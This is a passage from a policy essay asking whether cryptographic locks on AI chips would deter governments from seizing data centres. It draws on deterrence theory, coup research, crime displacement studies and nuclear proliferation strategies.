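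These results apply to seized chips only if those chips match the ones in the trials. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one in every thousand finished devices, and examining at least some of them in great physical detail. By their calculation, if 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and if 10,000 were compromised, the chance would be above 99.9%. The examiners would still have to recognise the alteration, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden changes harder to find. A government that had planted such a change would expect a short delay, whatever the public trials showed.

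## Do states avoid attacks that they expect to be slow?

Many governments have had to estimate how long a war would last, though none has had to judge how long a chip lock would hold. In *Conventional Deterrence*, the American political scientist Mearsheimer (1985) asked why some governments that faced a large non-nuclear war attacked and others held back. He concluded that deterrence tends to fail when a government believes it can win quickly and with few losses, and tends to hold when it expects a war of attrition, in which the two sides slowly wear each other down. If governments think about seizing chips in the same way, a lock that makes a seizure slow should deter them.

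### Three ways to attack

Mearsheimer (2026), in the lecture *Origins of the War In Ukraine*, describes three strategies open to an attacker:

- In a blitzkrieg, the attacker aims for a victory that is both quick and decisive. Deterrence fails if a government thinks it has this option.
- In a war of attrition, the attacker aims for a decisive victory but expects it to take a long time. A government that sees only this option does not attack.
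- With limited aims, the attacker takes a piece of the other side's territory and then defends it. This is the easiest strategy to carry out, but the victim keeps its army and usually fights on, so the war tends to become one of attrition anyway. Deterrence therefore usually holds here too.

The attacker's belief about how quickly it can win matters more than its real prospects. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 expecting a blitzkrieg, but fought a war of attrition for nearly four years. Mearsheimer thinks Germany would not have attacked if its leaders had foreseen this.

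He also allows that a government under enough political pressure to fight may choose limited aims even though it has no hope of a blitzkrieg. In 1973 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, knew that his army could not defeat Israel, so he ordered it to cross the Suez Canal, take a strip of the Sinai Peninsula and go on the defensive, to show Israel that Egypt had to have the Sinai back.

### Germany's change of plan, 1939 to 1940

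Germany's decision to attack France is a useful test because the plan changed much more than the armies or the terrain did. Poland fell within about five weeks of the German invasion in September 1939, and Hitler wanted to attack in the west that autumn. In an interview about his book *Conventional Deterrence*, Mearsheimer (2018) says that the German generals at first prevented this because they were not confident of success.

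The German generals had reason to doubt that they could win quickly. The plan they drew up in October 1939 sent the main force through Belgium, where the French and British armies would probably meet it head-on. It aimed to defeat as much of those armies as possible and to take territory for the air and sea war against Britain. The plan was closer to a limited-aims attack than to a blitzkrieg, and the likely result was a stalemate like the one of 1914 to 1918.

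In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying parts of the plan came down in Belgium, which gave Germany another reason to change it. General Erich von Manstein had already been arguing that one German force should draw the Allied armies north into Belgium while most of the tanks crossed the wooded hills of the Ardennes and drove to the Channel behind them. Hitler heard Manstein's case in February, and the army command issued a new plan along these lines the same month. Germany attacked on 10 May. Its tanks reached the Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

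This sequence fits the theory well, but other things also changed. Bad weather caused many of the postponements that winter, and the army used the time to train and re-equip. Historians also disagree about what Hitler expected. *Deterrence in 1939* (Alexandroff and Rosecrance, 1977) quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that he attacked to protect the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, and that the conquest of France was "an unforeseen bonus". Taylor's view is hard to reconcile with a plan designed to trap the Allied armies, though some German generals doubted that the plan would work.

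Alexandroff and Rosecrance focus more on the attack on Poland. Britain had promised to defend Poland but could threaten Germany only with a long war, and Germany's short-term prospects looked so good that it attacked anyway. In May 1939 the French commander, General Gamelin, told the Poles that France would launch a major offensive fifteen days after it began to mobilise. The same month another French general told the British that a hurried attack on Germany's fortified border was out of the question. Germany could expect to take Poland before it had to fight the long war.

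The prospect of a slow struggle may deter a state much less if the struggle comes after the state has taken what it wanted. Locks have an advantage here because the seizer must do the slow work before it can use the chips. Sanctions that take a year to hurt are more like Britain's promise to Poland, because the harm comes after the seizure.

### How strong is the evidence for the theory?

Mearsheimer mainly studied crises that led to major wars, including those between Israel and Egypt. He also studied one important case of restraint, the failure of Britain and France to attack Germany before May 1940. But because most of his cases ended in war, it is hard to tell from them how often a belief in quick victory leads to war. Suppose fifty governments had a plan for a quick victory and five of them attacked. A researcher who studied only the five wars would find such a plan behind every one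 and miss the forty-five governments that had a plan but did not attack.

A statistical test gives the theory partial support. *Military Strategy and the Outbreak of International Conflict* covers military disputes between 1903 and 1992 and compares states by whether their armies relied on rapid manoeuvre, as Germany's did in the Second World War. States with such armies started more disputes overall, but they were not more likely to start disputes that escalated to the use of force, which matter most for the theory. Even the first result could arise because governments that already want to attack choose armies suited to attacking.

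White's *Mearsheimer's Folly* (2017) disputes the theory's best-known application, the claim that the Soviet Union could not have won quickly in Europe. Using British government papers, White argues that NATO would have had less warning and less ammunition than Mearsheimer assumed. In 1977, British intelligence thought that warning of an attack might be only two days. In 1981, the Chiefs of Staff said the British army in Germany could not fight a conventional war for more than four days. White concludes that the Soviet side would have won even a war of attrition.

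If White is right, the Soviet Union could have won but did not attack. Perhaps its leaders did not know how weak NATO was, or perhaps nuclear weapons or a lack of motive held them back. White distinguishes a defence that deters from one that would work in a war. A weak lock might also deter for a time, but a state could test it privately on its own chips, whereas the Soviet Union could not fight a trial war against NATO.

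### When waiting looks worse

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a broader set of cases and put more weight on motive. Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *What Deters and Why*, took 16 factors from earlier research and sorted them into three groups:

- how strongly the aggressor is motivated
- how clearly the defender says what it wants to prevent and how it will respond
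- whether the aggressor finds the defender's threats credible and intimidating.

They used five leading factors to code 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country. They also studied four in depth: West Berlin in the early Cold War, the Nordic countries during the Cold War, Kuwait in 1990 and Georgia in 2008.

Mazarr and colleagues conclude that the aggressor's motive is the first variable and "in some ways decisive". A weakly motivated state is easy to deter, but deterring one that feels intensely threatened may be impossible. States seemed to attack more often out of desperation than opportunism. Mazarr and colleagues also found no case in which deterrence failed when the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions.

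These findings may not apply to every seizure of compute. The defender is always the United States, and the study leaves out smaller kinds of aggression. It is also easier to judge a state desperate once it has attacked. But the four detailed cases are a fairly close match for a host country that seizes foreign-owned chips, because they were chosen from places where the balance of local forces was against the United States. The other keyholders would have the same disadvantage if the chips were in country A.

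Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 is the standard example of desperation. According to Mearsheimer, Japan's leaders knew they could not defeat the United States decisively and hoped to avoid a war of attrition. Although they expected a long war to go badly, they attacked because they saw no prospect of negotiating an end to the American embargo, which had cut off Japan's oil that summer. Japan was using up reserves it could not replace, so its leaders expected to be weaker every month they waited.

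In the earlier decision model, a ten-month delay makes a seizure worth about −14 to A. This deters A unless it expects complying to be even worse. If A valued complying at less than −55, it would seize the chips however long the locks held, because −55 is the lowest value a seizure could have in that example.

If the other keyholders pushed A to that point by withholding approvals, offering to restore A's access would be more useful than strengthening the locks. Mazarr and colleagues similarly recommend a "firm but flexible" approach, because leaving an adversary no way out can provoke the attack the defender wants to prevent.

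### Russia's ten-day plan

Russia seems to have been wrongly confident of a quick victory when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. RUSI's *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, whose authors had access to data from the Ukrainian General Staff, describes a plan to invade within ten days, occupy the country and make annexation possible by August. Russia used deception to draw Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv and achieved a 12 to 1 advantage in troops north of the city. But the secrecy that made this possible also left Russian units unprepared to carry out the plan, and Russia had no fallback. When it did not win quickly, its position worsened as Ukraine mobilised.

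Mearsheimer disagrees with this account. He argues that Russia had limited aims and wanted to keep Ukraine out of NATO because Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, saw Ukrainian membership as a threat to Russia's existence. He estimates that Russia sent at most 190,000 troops, whereas Germany used 1.5 million to take the western half of Poland in 1939. He also points out that Russia proposed negotiations the day after it invaded.

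The size of the force shows that Russia was unprepared for a long campaign to conquer Ukraine, but not that Russian leaders expected a long campaign. A government that expected the Ukrainian state to collapse would also have sent too few troops, and it might have offered talks to accept a surrender. RUSI's *Captured Russian documents reveal Moscow's 10-day plan to take over the country* (2022) reports that the Russians had a list of people to kill, intimidate or target as collaborators, which suggests that they planned to control the country. RUSI's main report is not conclusive, however, because much of its source material could not be published and it is presented as testimony rather than an academic study.

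The theory can explain both versions. If Russia expected a quick victory, deterrence failed for the usual reason, and if it had limited aims, deterrence failed because political pressure was unusually strong. Nobody measured that pressure independently before the war, so the theory is hard to refute. RUSI's version gives more reason to worry that locks might not deter seizure. In that version, Russia's leaders overlooked a large, visible obstacle, the Ukrainian army's ability to keep fighting, and a leader might overlook a lock inside a chip even more easily.

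### Taking a little, quickly

Some governments try to avoid a long war by taking so little that the victim will not fight for it. Political scientists call this a fait accompli. Soldiers quickly occupy a small area, usually without firing a shot, and then hold it, according to War on the Rocks. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014. Altman's research note *By fait accompli, not coercion* counts 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016 and finds that states gained territory by threats much less often.

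Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book shows that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small seizures have continued. Many governments evidently thought they could take territory without a war of attrition, though some miscalculated and started a war. White criticises Mearsheimer for ignoring such opportunistic grabs. In 1980 the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, warned the prime minister that a short war launched with little warning was "far more attractive" to the Soviet Union.

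Preparing for an invasion may do little to prevent these grabs. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, says that American deterrence efforts often focus on invasions. Slides published by NSI (2018) recommend tripwires, which are small forces placed so that an attacker cannot take the territory without fighting them, like the Western troops in West Berlin. The slides also warn that other states may see a new tripwire as a provocation.

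Country A's night-time occupation of the data centre is also a fait accompli. But Russia controlled Crimea as soon as its soldiers held the peninsula, whereas A would hold a building full of chips that the lock kept from working. A would have to keep other states from reacting while its engineers tried to unlock the chips. It might manage this if the occupation soon came to look normal, since the soldiers would be standing guard, the engineers would be out of sight, and another government would have to start the fighting. Foreign technicians at the site could serve as a tripwire because A would have to expel or detain them, which might make a strong response more likely.

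A lock does little to deter a leader who mainly wants to be seen seizing the compute, and such leaders may be common. The Dickey Center reports that the motives for taking territory are often image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers.

### Is a locked chip like a long war?

Governments fear a war of attrition because it kills their soldiers, drains their economies and may end in defeat. Waiting for engineers to unlock chips has none of these effects in itself, so it resembles attrition only if A badly needs the compute soon or expects other states to act during the wait.

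Trying a shortcut is therefore less dangerous for A than it was for Germany or Russia. A failed blitzkrieg usually leaves the attacker in a war of attrition, but if A tries and fails to unlock the chips quickly, it may be no worse off than if it had planned for ten months of work from the start.

A could also think of several shortcuts, such as a reusable flaw, stolen keys or threats against other keyholders. Suppose each shortcut has a 15% chance of getting the chips running within a month, the chances are independent, and the delay is ten months if they all fail. With the payoffs from the earlier example, complying is worth 20. If A has one shortcut, seizing the chips is worth about −1, so A complies. If A has four, there is a 48% chance that at least one will work and seizing is worth about 29, so A seizes the chips even though each shortcut would probably fail.

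In the autumn of 1939, a German attack on France looked like the start of another long war. By February it looked much less so to Hitler, mainly because Manstein had proposed a different route. A lock could similarly stop deterring an attack if one engineer found a flaw in it. A successful laboratory test would give A's leader better grounds than Hitler had for expecting quick success, since the German plan remained a gamble until the tanks broke through.

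## Do barriers prevent attempts, or only make them fail?

A barrier can discourage people from attacking, or it can defeat those who attack anyway. These effects are hard to separate in the history of war, partly because the best-known cases are wars that governments decided to fight. Coups are better evidence because a coup attempt is a public event that either removes the ruler or fails, so researchers can count attempts and successes separately. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) uses a worldwide list of 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded.

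### Rival forces and coup attempts

Rulers who fear their own army often create other armed forces to check it, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The new force takes orders from the ruler or a civilian ministry instead of the generals, and it can reach the places plotters would need to capture.

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) tested counterbalancing using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries. It found that counterbalancing made coup attempts more likely to fail but no less common. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin said in an interview with Hamilton College that counterbalancing "doesn't actually deter coup attempts". *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) explains that many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced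 and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had kept them there. Her 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, covers 110 countries over fifty years.

Powell's dissertation estimates the size of these effects using data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008. He used a statistical model with two linked parts. The first estimates the chance that a country has a coup attempt in a given year. The second estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, and adjusts for the fact that recorded attempts are not a random sample, because plotters choose when to act. The table shows how these estimates change when a country moves from low to high on each measure (for most of them, from the 20th to the 80th percentile).

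| What increases | Yearly chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending per soldier | falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | also falls |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier | falls by 31% | no significant change |
| Paramilitary share of armed personnel | no significant change | falls by 31% |
| Index of counterbalancing | no significant change | falls from 69% to 36% |
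| Number of separate ground forces | no significant change | falls from 77% to 22% |

Money and equipment make soldiers more content with their ruler and are associated with fewer coup attempts. Rival forces, which obstruct soldiers who attempt a coup, are associated with more failures.

Preventing coup attempts and making them fail can protect a ruler about equally well. Suppose a country has a 3% chance of a coup attempt each year. Counterbalancing that lowered the success rate from 69% to 36% would reduce the yearly chance of a successful coup from about 2.1% to 1.1% without preventing any attempts. If half of all attempts succeed, the drop in attempts associated with higher spending would reduce that chance from about 1.7% to 1%.

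However, a ruler who relies on rival forces faces more failed coups, and these do damage of their own. De Bruin gives the example of Turkey, where President Erdoğan used the failed coup of 2016 to purge the army and the public service, arrest opponents and close media organisations. A failed seizure of compute would also do harm. The data centre might be damaged or stand idle for months, and the seizer and the other keyholders would probably have stopped trading with each other.

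### Does any of the evidence point the other way?

Powell has described counterbalancing as more effective than it appears in these numbers. His journal article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, calls both rival forces and generous funding effective deterrents of "coup activity", a phrase that could cover attempts, successes or both. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) cites his 2012 work as evidence that counterbalancing undermines soldiers' ability to attempt a coup. The 2012 article covers 1961 to 2000, so its results may differ somewhat from the dissertation's. But in the dissertation's separate results for attempts, none of the three measures of rival forces has a statistically significant effect.

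Powell found that the counterbalancing index had no significant effect on coup attempts, but he could have missed a modest reduction because gaps in the data forced him to drop 49 countries and more than 71% of his observations. His other two measures had better coverage and also showed no significant effect on attempts, as did De Bruin's separately collected data. Gutmann, an economist who reviewed De Bruin's book, writes that his own research has also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He cites Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, which according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* tested 66 proposed causes of coups in three million variations of a statistical model.

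A more serious problem is that rulers do not create guards at random. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) built an index of how vulnerable a government is to a coup, based on the strength of civil society, the government's legitimacy and whether it had suffered a recent coup. They counted 7 coups and attempts in 1,366 years of government in the quarter of their data ranked safest by the index, compared with 198 in 1,369 years in the quarter ranked least safe.

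Belkin and Schofer then showed that the governments most at risk do the most counterbalancing. They did not test whether counterbalancing reduces attempts, and this pattern makes that hard to test. Suppose high-risk governments face a 20% chance of an attempt each year and low-risk governments face 10%. If only the high-risk governments create guards, and the guards halve their risk, both groups end up at 10%. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that guards have no effect.

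Researchers try to correct for this. Powell's model controls for recent coups, wealth, economic growth and type of government. But a ruler may know things about his officers that no dataset records. The same problem affects De Bruin's finding that new forces provoke coups. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, she acknowledges that she cannot rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create new forces because they expect a coup, which then happens.

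Single cases are no easier to interpret. Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire for more than thirty years and surrounded himself with rival forces, including a presidential division, a civil guard and several favoured brigades. Powell writes that these obstacles deterred would-be plotters. He quotes a 1996 report by Steven Metz, which said the obstacles "did not prevent coup attempts" but kept them from succeeding. Powell objects that Metz was counting plots that nobody put into action. If so, they disagree partly about what counts as an attempt. Mobutu was also buying his soldiers' goodwill, which makes the effect of the obstacles harder to isolate. Spending per soldier rose from $1,280 in 1966 to $2,687 in 1975, while the army more than doubled in size.

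The coup research gives good evidence that rival forces make attempts fail, but little evidence that they prevent attempts. Some evidence suggests that they provoke attempts, but the timing could have another explanation.

### How rival forces defeat a coup

A guard could make a coup harder in two ways. Officers from separate forces rarely meet, so they have trouble planning together without arousing suspicion. The guard may also fight back, because its members know that a new ruler would see them as a threat and might disband or demote them.

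De Bruin compared these explanations in her sixteen cases, twelve failed coups and four successful ones. She found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating.

This finding is awkward for a lock that needs three signatures out of five, because such a lock is mainly an obstacle to coordination. Country A must find two partners or spend months on engineering, but the lock gives no one a reason to resist A during those months. Some keyholders would resist anyway, because they fear what A might do with the compute or because their own companies had been using it. Others might prefer to sell their signatures. In the earlier decision model, a strong lock lengthens the delay, but the stopping rate depends on what the other states stand to lose.

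Keyholders are also in a weaker position than a presidential guard, which is already armed and in the capital when a coup begins. The keyholders would be abroad, and after refusing to sign they would still have to agree on what to do next. But they would have more time, because coups are usually over within days, while A's engineers might need ten months.

Resistance can also increase the risk of war. De Bruin finds that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but that the risk is higher if the ruler has an armed counterweight. For example, she compares a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. A lock that keeps a seizure undecided for months would give other states more time to stop it, but it would also give the two sides more time to start fighting.

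### Why plotters go ahead anyway

It is odd that rival forces do not clearly reduce coup attempts if they halve the chance of success, because plotters do seem to care about their odds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on coups, reports that the expected likelihood of success significantly affects whether people attempt one.

One explanation is that a guard changes more than a coup's odds of success. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that officers value a successful coup at 100 and expect to lose 50 if it fails. If a guard cuts the chance of success from 69% to 36%, the value of an attempt falls from about 54 to 4. If leaving the ruler in office is worth 20 to the officers, the lower odds alone should deter them.

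But the guard also makes leaving the ruler in office less attractive to the officers. Powell notes in a 2014 article that counterbalancing takes important resources away from the regular army, and De Bruin describes the resentment that follows. If the officers lose so much budget and prestige that leaving the ruler in place is worth nothing to them, an attempt worth 4 is still the better choice. The guard might deter some armies and provoke others, which would leave the total number of attempts about the same.

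Timing makes this worse because a new force takes time to recruit and train. While the ruler is building it, an attempt is still worth about 54, but the officers can see that it will soon be worth only 4. Officers who were content to wait because they could act later now have to act soon or give up the option. This would fit De Bruin's finding that the danger rises in the year after a new force appears. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), which is about how dictators counterbalance without provoking the army, also starts from research suggesting that timing is essential.

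For governed compute, the dangerous period could be much longer than a year. Ansari cites estimates that locked chips would take about four years to spread after developers finished designing them. A government that expected its access to depend on foreign signatures by the end of that period might want to seize unlocked chips at the beginning. Keyholders could reduce this incentive by offering more in return for accepting the locks, or by announcing the locks only when the first locked chips were ready to ship. But the plan would be hard to keep secret, because several governments would have to negotiate the rules in advance.

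The kind of barrier may matter too. When De Bruin separated the new forces by type, she found that militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt in the following year, but she found no significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police. Her case studies fit this only partly. The paramilitary police in Sierra Leone and Cuba did not provoke their armies into a successful coup, while Mali's militia was followed by one. But Ghana's presidential guard was also followed by a successful coup, even though she found no significant effect for that type of force.

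Kenya suggests how measures to protect a government can both provoke a coup and defeat it. President Daniel arap Moi filled the military with members of his own ethnic group, the Kalenjin. In Powell's account, this alienated the air force, which was still mostly Luo and Kikuyu, and it attempted a bloody coup in 1982. The coup failed. Kenya also had a paramilitary force, the General Service Unit, which was a quarter the size of the regular army but which some observers thought could crush the army on its own. De Bruin includes Moi's Kenya among the cases in which counterbalancing affected the outcome. In Powell's account, the ethnic reshuffle, not the paramilitary force, provoked the attempt, so the case is better evidence about the effects of threatening a group's status than about the effects of guards.

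A lock that applied only to some countries' chips could threaten a state's status in a similar way. The exporting state would be showing its customers that it did not trust them, while keeping unlocked chips for itself.

### Burglars, gangs and hijackers

Research on crime is more encouraging. Stein and Levi (2023), in *Testing Deterrence by Denial*, used experiments and natural experiments in criminology to assess whether making attacks harder would deter terrorists, which is difficult to test directly. They conclude that physical hardening, such as stronger doors and barriers, and human guardians can deter, while public surveillance is less effective. They also take studies of individual offenders, gangs and mafias to suggest that blocked attackers would not simply move elsewhere. They think denial works by raising the risk of failure.

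Experiments avoid the main problem in the coup research, where researchers cannot assign presidential guards to dictators at random. If researchers choose at random which streets get extra patrols, those streets are no more dangerous to begin with than the others.

Crime data have a different weakness because they often miss failed attempts. If a burglar pushes at a reinforced door and gives up, the owner may never know. Recorded burglaries can therefore fall both because some burglars fail and because others never try. Failed coups make the news, so this gap in the crime data could explain some of the apparent difference between burglars and soldiers. It matters less for guards and patrols, because most offenders who see a guard presumably leave before trying anything.

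Displacement, in which a blocked attacker switches to another method, target or time, also seems less common in crime than people tend to expect. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed about a hundred evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in roughly a quarter of the comparisons they could make, and found about as often that crime also fell in places or categories the project had not protected. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was usually smaller than the project's reduction.

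Barriers to one kind of attack can lead terrorists to attempt another. In a well-known 1993 study, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Groups that wanted hostages could still take them elsewhere.

Differences in what the attackers wanted and what researchers counted help reconcile these findings. Many crime-prevention projects protect a street or a car park, and the evaluators look for extra crime nearby. An offender who acts on impulse, or who knows only one neighbourhood, may not look for another target, whereas a terrorist group with a lasting aim can plan a different kind of attack. The defence may still be worthwhile. If metal detectors prevented ten hijackings and led to four kidnappings, there would be six fewer attacks, although someone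 who counted only hijackings would report ten fewer.

A lock could produce the same kind of misleading count. Governments would see fewer attempts to seize data centres by force and might conclude that the locks had worked, even if some of the states that held back were secretly collecting unlocked chips. Later sections examine evidence from nuclear weapons programmes and the chip trade that helps show whether states would do this.

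The location checks that Nvidia already offers are a form of surveillance, the kind of protection that Stein and Levi found less effective. Chip locks would fall under their category of physical hardening. Foreign technicians or inspectors at a data centre would be closest to human guardians, although an army could remove them far more easily than a burglar could remove a security guard.

### Which attackers would a state resemble?

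Thieves and coup plotters probably differ largely because of their alternatives. A thief who passes up a locked car loses almost nothing, because he can try another car or come back another day. Soldiers who want to rule a country have only one government to overthrow. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* describes coups as all-or-nothing gambles. Plotters may also find it dangerous to stop, because the ruler has more time to discover them and a conspirator who backs out might inform on the rest.

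Waiting is more dangerous in a country with recent coups, because officers there have good reason to think that somebody else will act if they don't. Powell estimates that a country that had a coup attempt in the previous year has a 38% chance of another in the current year. The chance falls to about 17% after five quiet years and about 5% after ten.

A state considering a seizure could be in either position. A host country that wants more computing power for its universities and companies can rent it abroad, buy other chips or use smaller models. Its leaders would not face prison if they dropped the idea. The crime evidence is the better guide to how such a state would act, and a lock that makes seizure slow and uncertain would probably deter it. Some of the deterred states would look for compute elsewhere.

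A major power has even more alternatives and a stronger motive to use them. If it believes that advanced AI will decide its security, it resembles the terrorist group more than the opportunistic thief. Locks on one set of chips could lead it to build its own chips, steal keys or prepare in secret, and it has the money and engineers to do so.

A coup plotter's position is most like that of a desperate government, such as Japan's in 1941. If such a government saw the compute in its own territory as its last chance, a lock might make the seizure fail without preventing the attempt.

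De Bruin says her book covers traditional military coups and not self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes more power. That limits how far it applies to a ruler who takes domestic compute to hold on to power, though he seems an even closer match for a coup plotter because he is acting outside the law to control the state. Few of the people with reasons to resist him could retake a data centre. Her evidence suggests that a lock would help them much more if some armed force would lose its position under his plan.

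Most governments should be easier to deter than officers who are already conspiring and can hardly ask many colleagues whether their plan is sensible. A government can consult its engineers, diplomats and finance ministry before it decides, and it can study the idea for months and then quietly drop it. This advantage shrinks if the leader shares the plan with only a few people, as Russia's did before the invasion of Ukraine.

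Powell's result on military spending fits the earlier point that a state with a generous share of approved computing has less reason to seize more. The analogy is limited because rich governments can afford to spend more on soldiers and may also be safer for other reasons. National wealth seemed to reduce coup attempts when Powell left military spending out of his model, but the effect disappeared when he included it. He concludes that wealth protects rulers by giving them the means to keep their armies content, but the effects of wealth and military spending are hard to separate.

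Giving an army better equipment to keep it loyal might also make a coup more likely to succeed if the army did turn against the ruler, though Powell found no sign of this. Giving a state a larger share of compute carries a similar risk, since a state that has worked with locked chips for years would have more of them within reach and more engineers who understood them.

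## Do states that fear being stopped give up or go covert?

Coup plotters who wait risk discovery within weeks. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons faced that risk for years, because making enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb is slow. They also knew that other states might respond to a discovery with sanctions or an air strike. Some gave up, and others tried to finish before anyone noticed.

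### Four ways to seek a bomb

Most research on nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, asks why governments want the bomb. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asked how they try to get it and described four strategies:

- A sprinter builds a bomb as fast as it can and does not worry much about who knows.
- A hider builds in secret and accepts slower progress as the price.
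- A state in sheltered pursuit builds while a major power that could stop it chooses not to.
- A hedger develops some of the technology but stops short of a bomb, so that it could build one faster later.

Narang's later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, predicts which strategy a state will choose. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, describes the prediction as a sequence of questions:

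1. Does the state face an acute threat to its security? If not, it hedges.
2. Has a great power formally promised to defend it? If so, it hedges in case the promise fails, as Japan does.
3. Do its leaders agree that it should build a bomb? If not, it hedges until they do.
4. Could other states stop it by military or economic means? If not, it sprints.
5. Would a major power shelter it? If so, it builds under that protection. If not, it hides.

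At least 29 states have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. Of these, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of the book, gives the results for hiders. The figure for hedgers below is what remains after subtracting the other groups.

| Strategy | States | Built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | 6: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 |
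| Sheltered pursuit | 3: Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 |
| Hiding | 10, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa | 1 (South Africa) |
| Hedging only | at least 10, including Japan, Sweden and Switzerland | 0 |

The contrast between hiding and the other two ways of building a bomb is large, but the categories exaggerate it. When a major power discovers a secret programme, the state may be counted as sheltered if the power tolerates the programme, but it still counts as a failed hider if the power stops it.

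MIT reports that Narang's model correctly predicts more than 85% of the historical cases. Switzer considers it a useful rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. He points out that the model's first question partly repeats the reason a state wanted a bomb, and that a state's trust in its protector matters more than a signed treaty.

Fear of being stopped enters the theory only at the fourth question, when the state already faces an acute threat, has no guarantor and has leaders who agree on seeking a bomb. For such a state, the theory predicts that vulnerability changes how it builds the bomb. The theory therefore explains little about states that dropped the idea earlier because they expected to be stopped.

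### How the hiders worked, and how others found them

Governments learned of hidden nuclear programmes in many ways. South Korea drew attention in the 1970s by trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. A Soviet satellite spotted South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert in 1977. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear engineer in Taiwan, spied for the CIA and left for the United States in January 1988. In 2003 Western officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Inspectors uncovered most of Iraq's programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

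Fear of discovery also affected how states engineered their programmes. Narang told Dizikes (2017), in *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats*, that hiding a programme makes it less efficient, which gives others more time to find it. He told Shellenberger, in *How Nations Go Nuclear*, that uranium enrichment is probably easier to hide than a reactor, though possibly less efficient. He added that a determined state would probably try both, because if it lost one it might still be able to hide the other.

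Bomb programmes have become slower. Those that began before 1970 all succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, and they took about seventeen years. Secrecy probably accounts for some of this, along with tighter controls on equipment and poor management.

South Africa succeeded through good concealment and some luck. According to MIT, the United States suspected a weapons programme but had little concrete information, partly because it watched the southern hemisphere less closely. Other states knew something was happening, but that was not enough to stop the programme. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it told the world in 1993.

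It is surprising that so many states hid their programmes when the odds of success were one in ten. A one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 100 is worth only 10, half of what complying was worth in the earlier decision model. Leaders may have thought their own odds were much better. They may also have expected a mild penalty. Narang told MIT that such leaders often calculate that "they'll lose the program but not the regime". Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was within weeks of finishing a reactor when Israeli jets destroyed it in 2007, and he stayed in power for another seventeen years. Saddam Hussein of Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya did lose power, but neither had an active bomb programme at the time.

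### Deterrence by early detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites under agreements called safeguards. Paragraph 28 of its model agreement, INFCIRC/153, gives the aim as "timely detection" of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes, and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The agency has no force to stop a state from taking the material, so it can only raise the alarm and rely on governments' fear of detection to deter them.

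For this to work, inspectors must discover the diversion while the state still has a lot of work left. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, but would need one to three months starting from spent reactor fuel and three to twelve months starting from low-enriched uranium.

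Suppose inspectors check every month and governments need another two months to agree on a response. A state that needs twelve months to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb components still has at least nine months of work left when the response begins, but one that needs only three may already have finished. A state that diverts plutonium metal could finish before the next inspection. Safeguards therefore protect some materials much better than others, even if inspectors do everything right.

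After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards, hoping to make one bomb within months. The Gulf War interrupted the work. Iraq's plan resembles a seizure of governed compute more than an ordinary bomb programme does, because Iraq already held the material and had only to break the rules on its use. The risk of detection did not deter Iraq, which was already facing a war.

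The original safeguards could also miss undeclared activity, because inspectors mostly checked material that states had declared. Iraq's main programme used undeclared equipment, some of it at the site the inspectors were visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but states can decline to join it.

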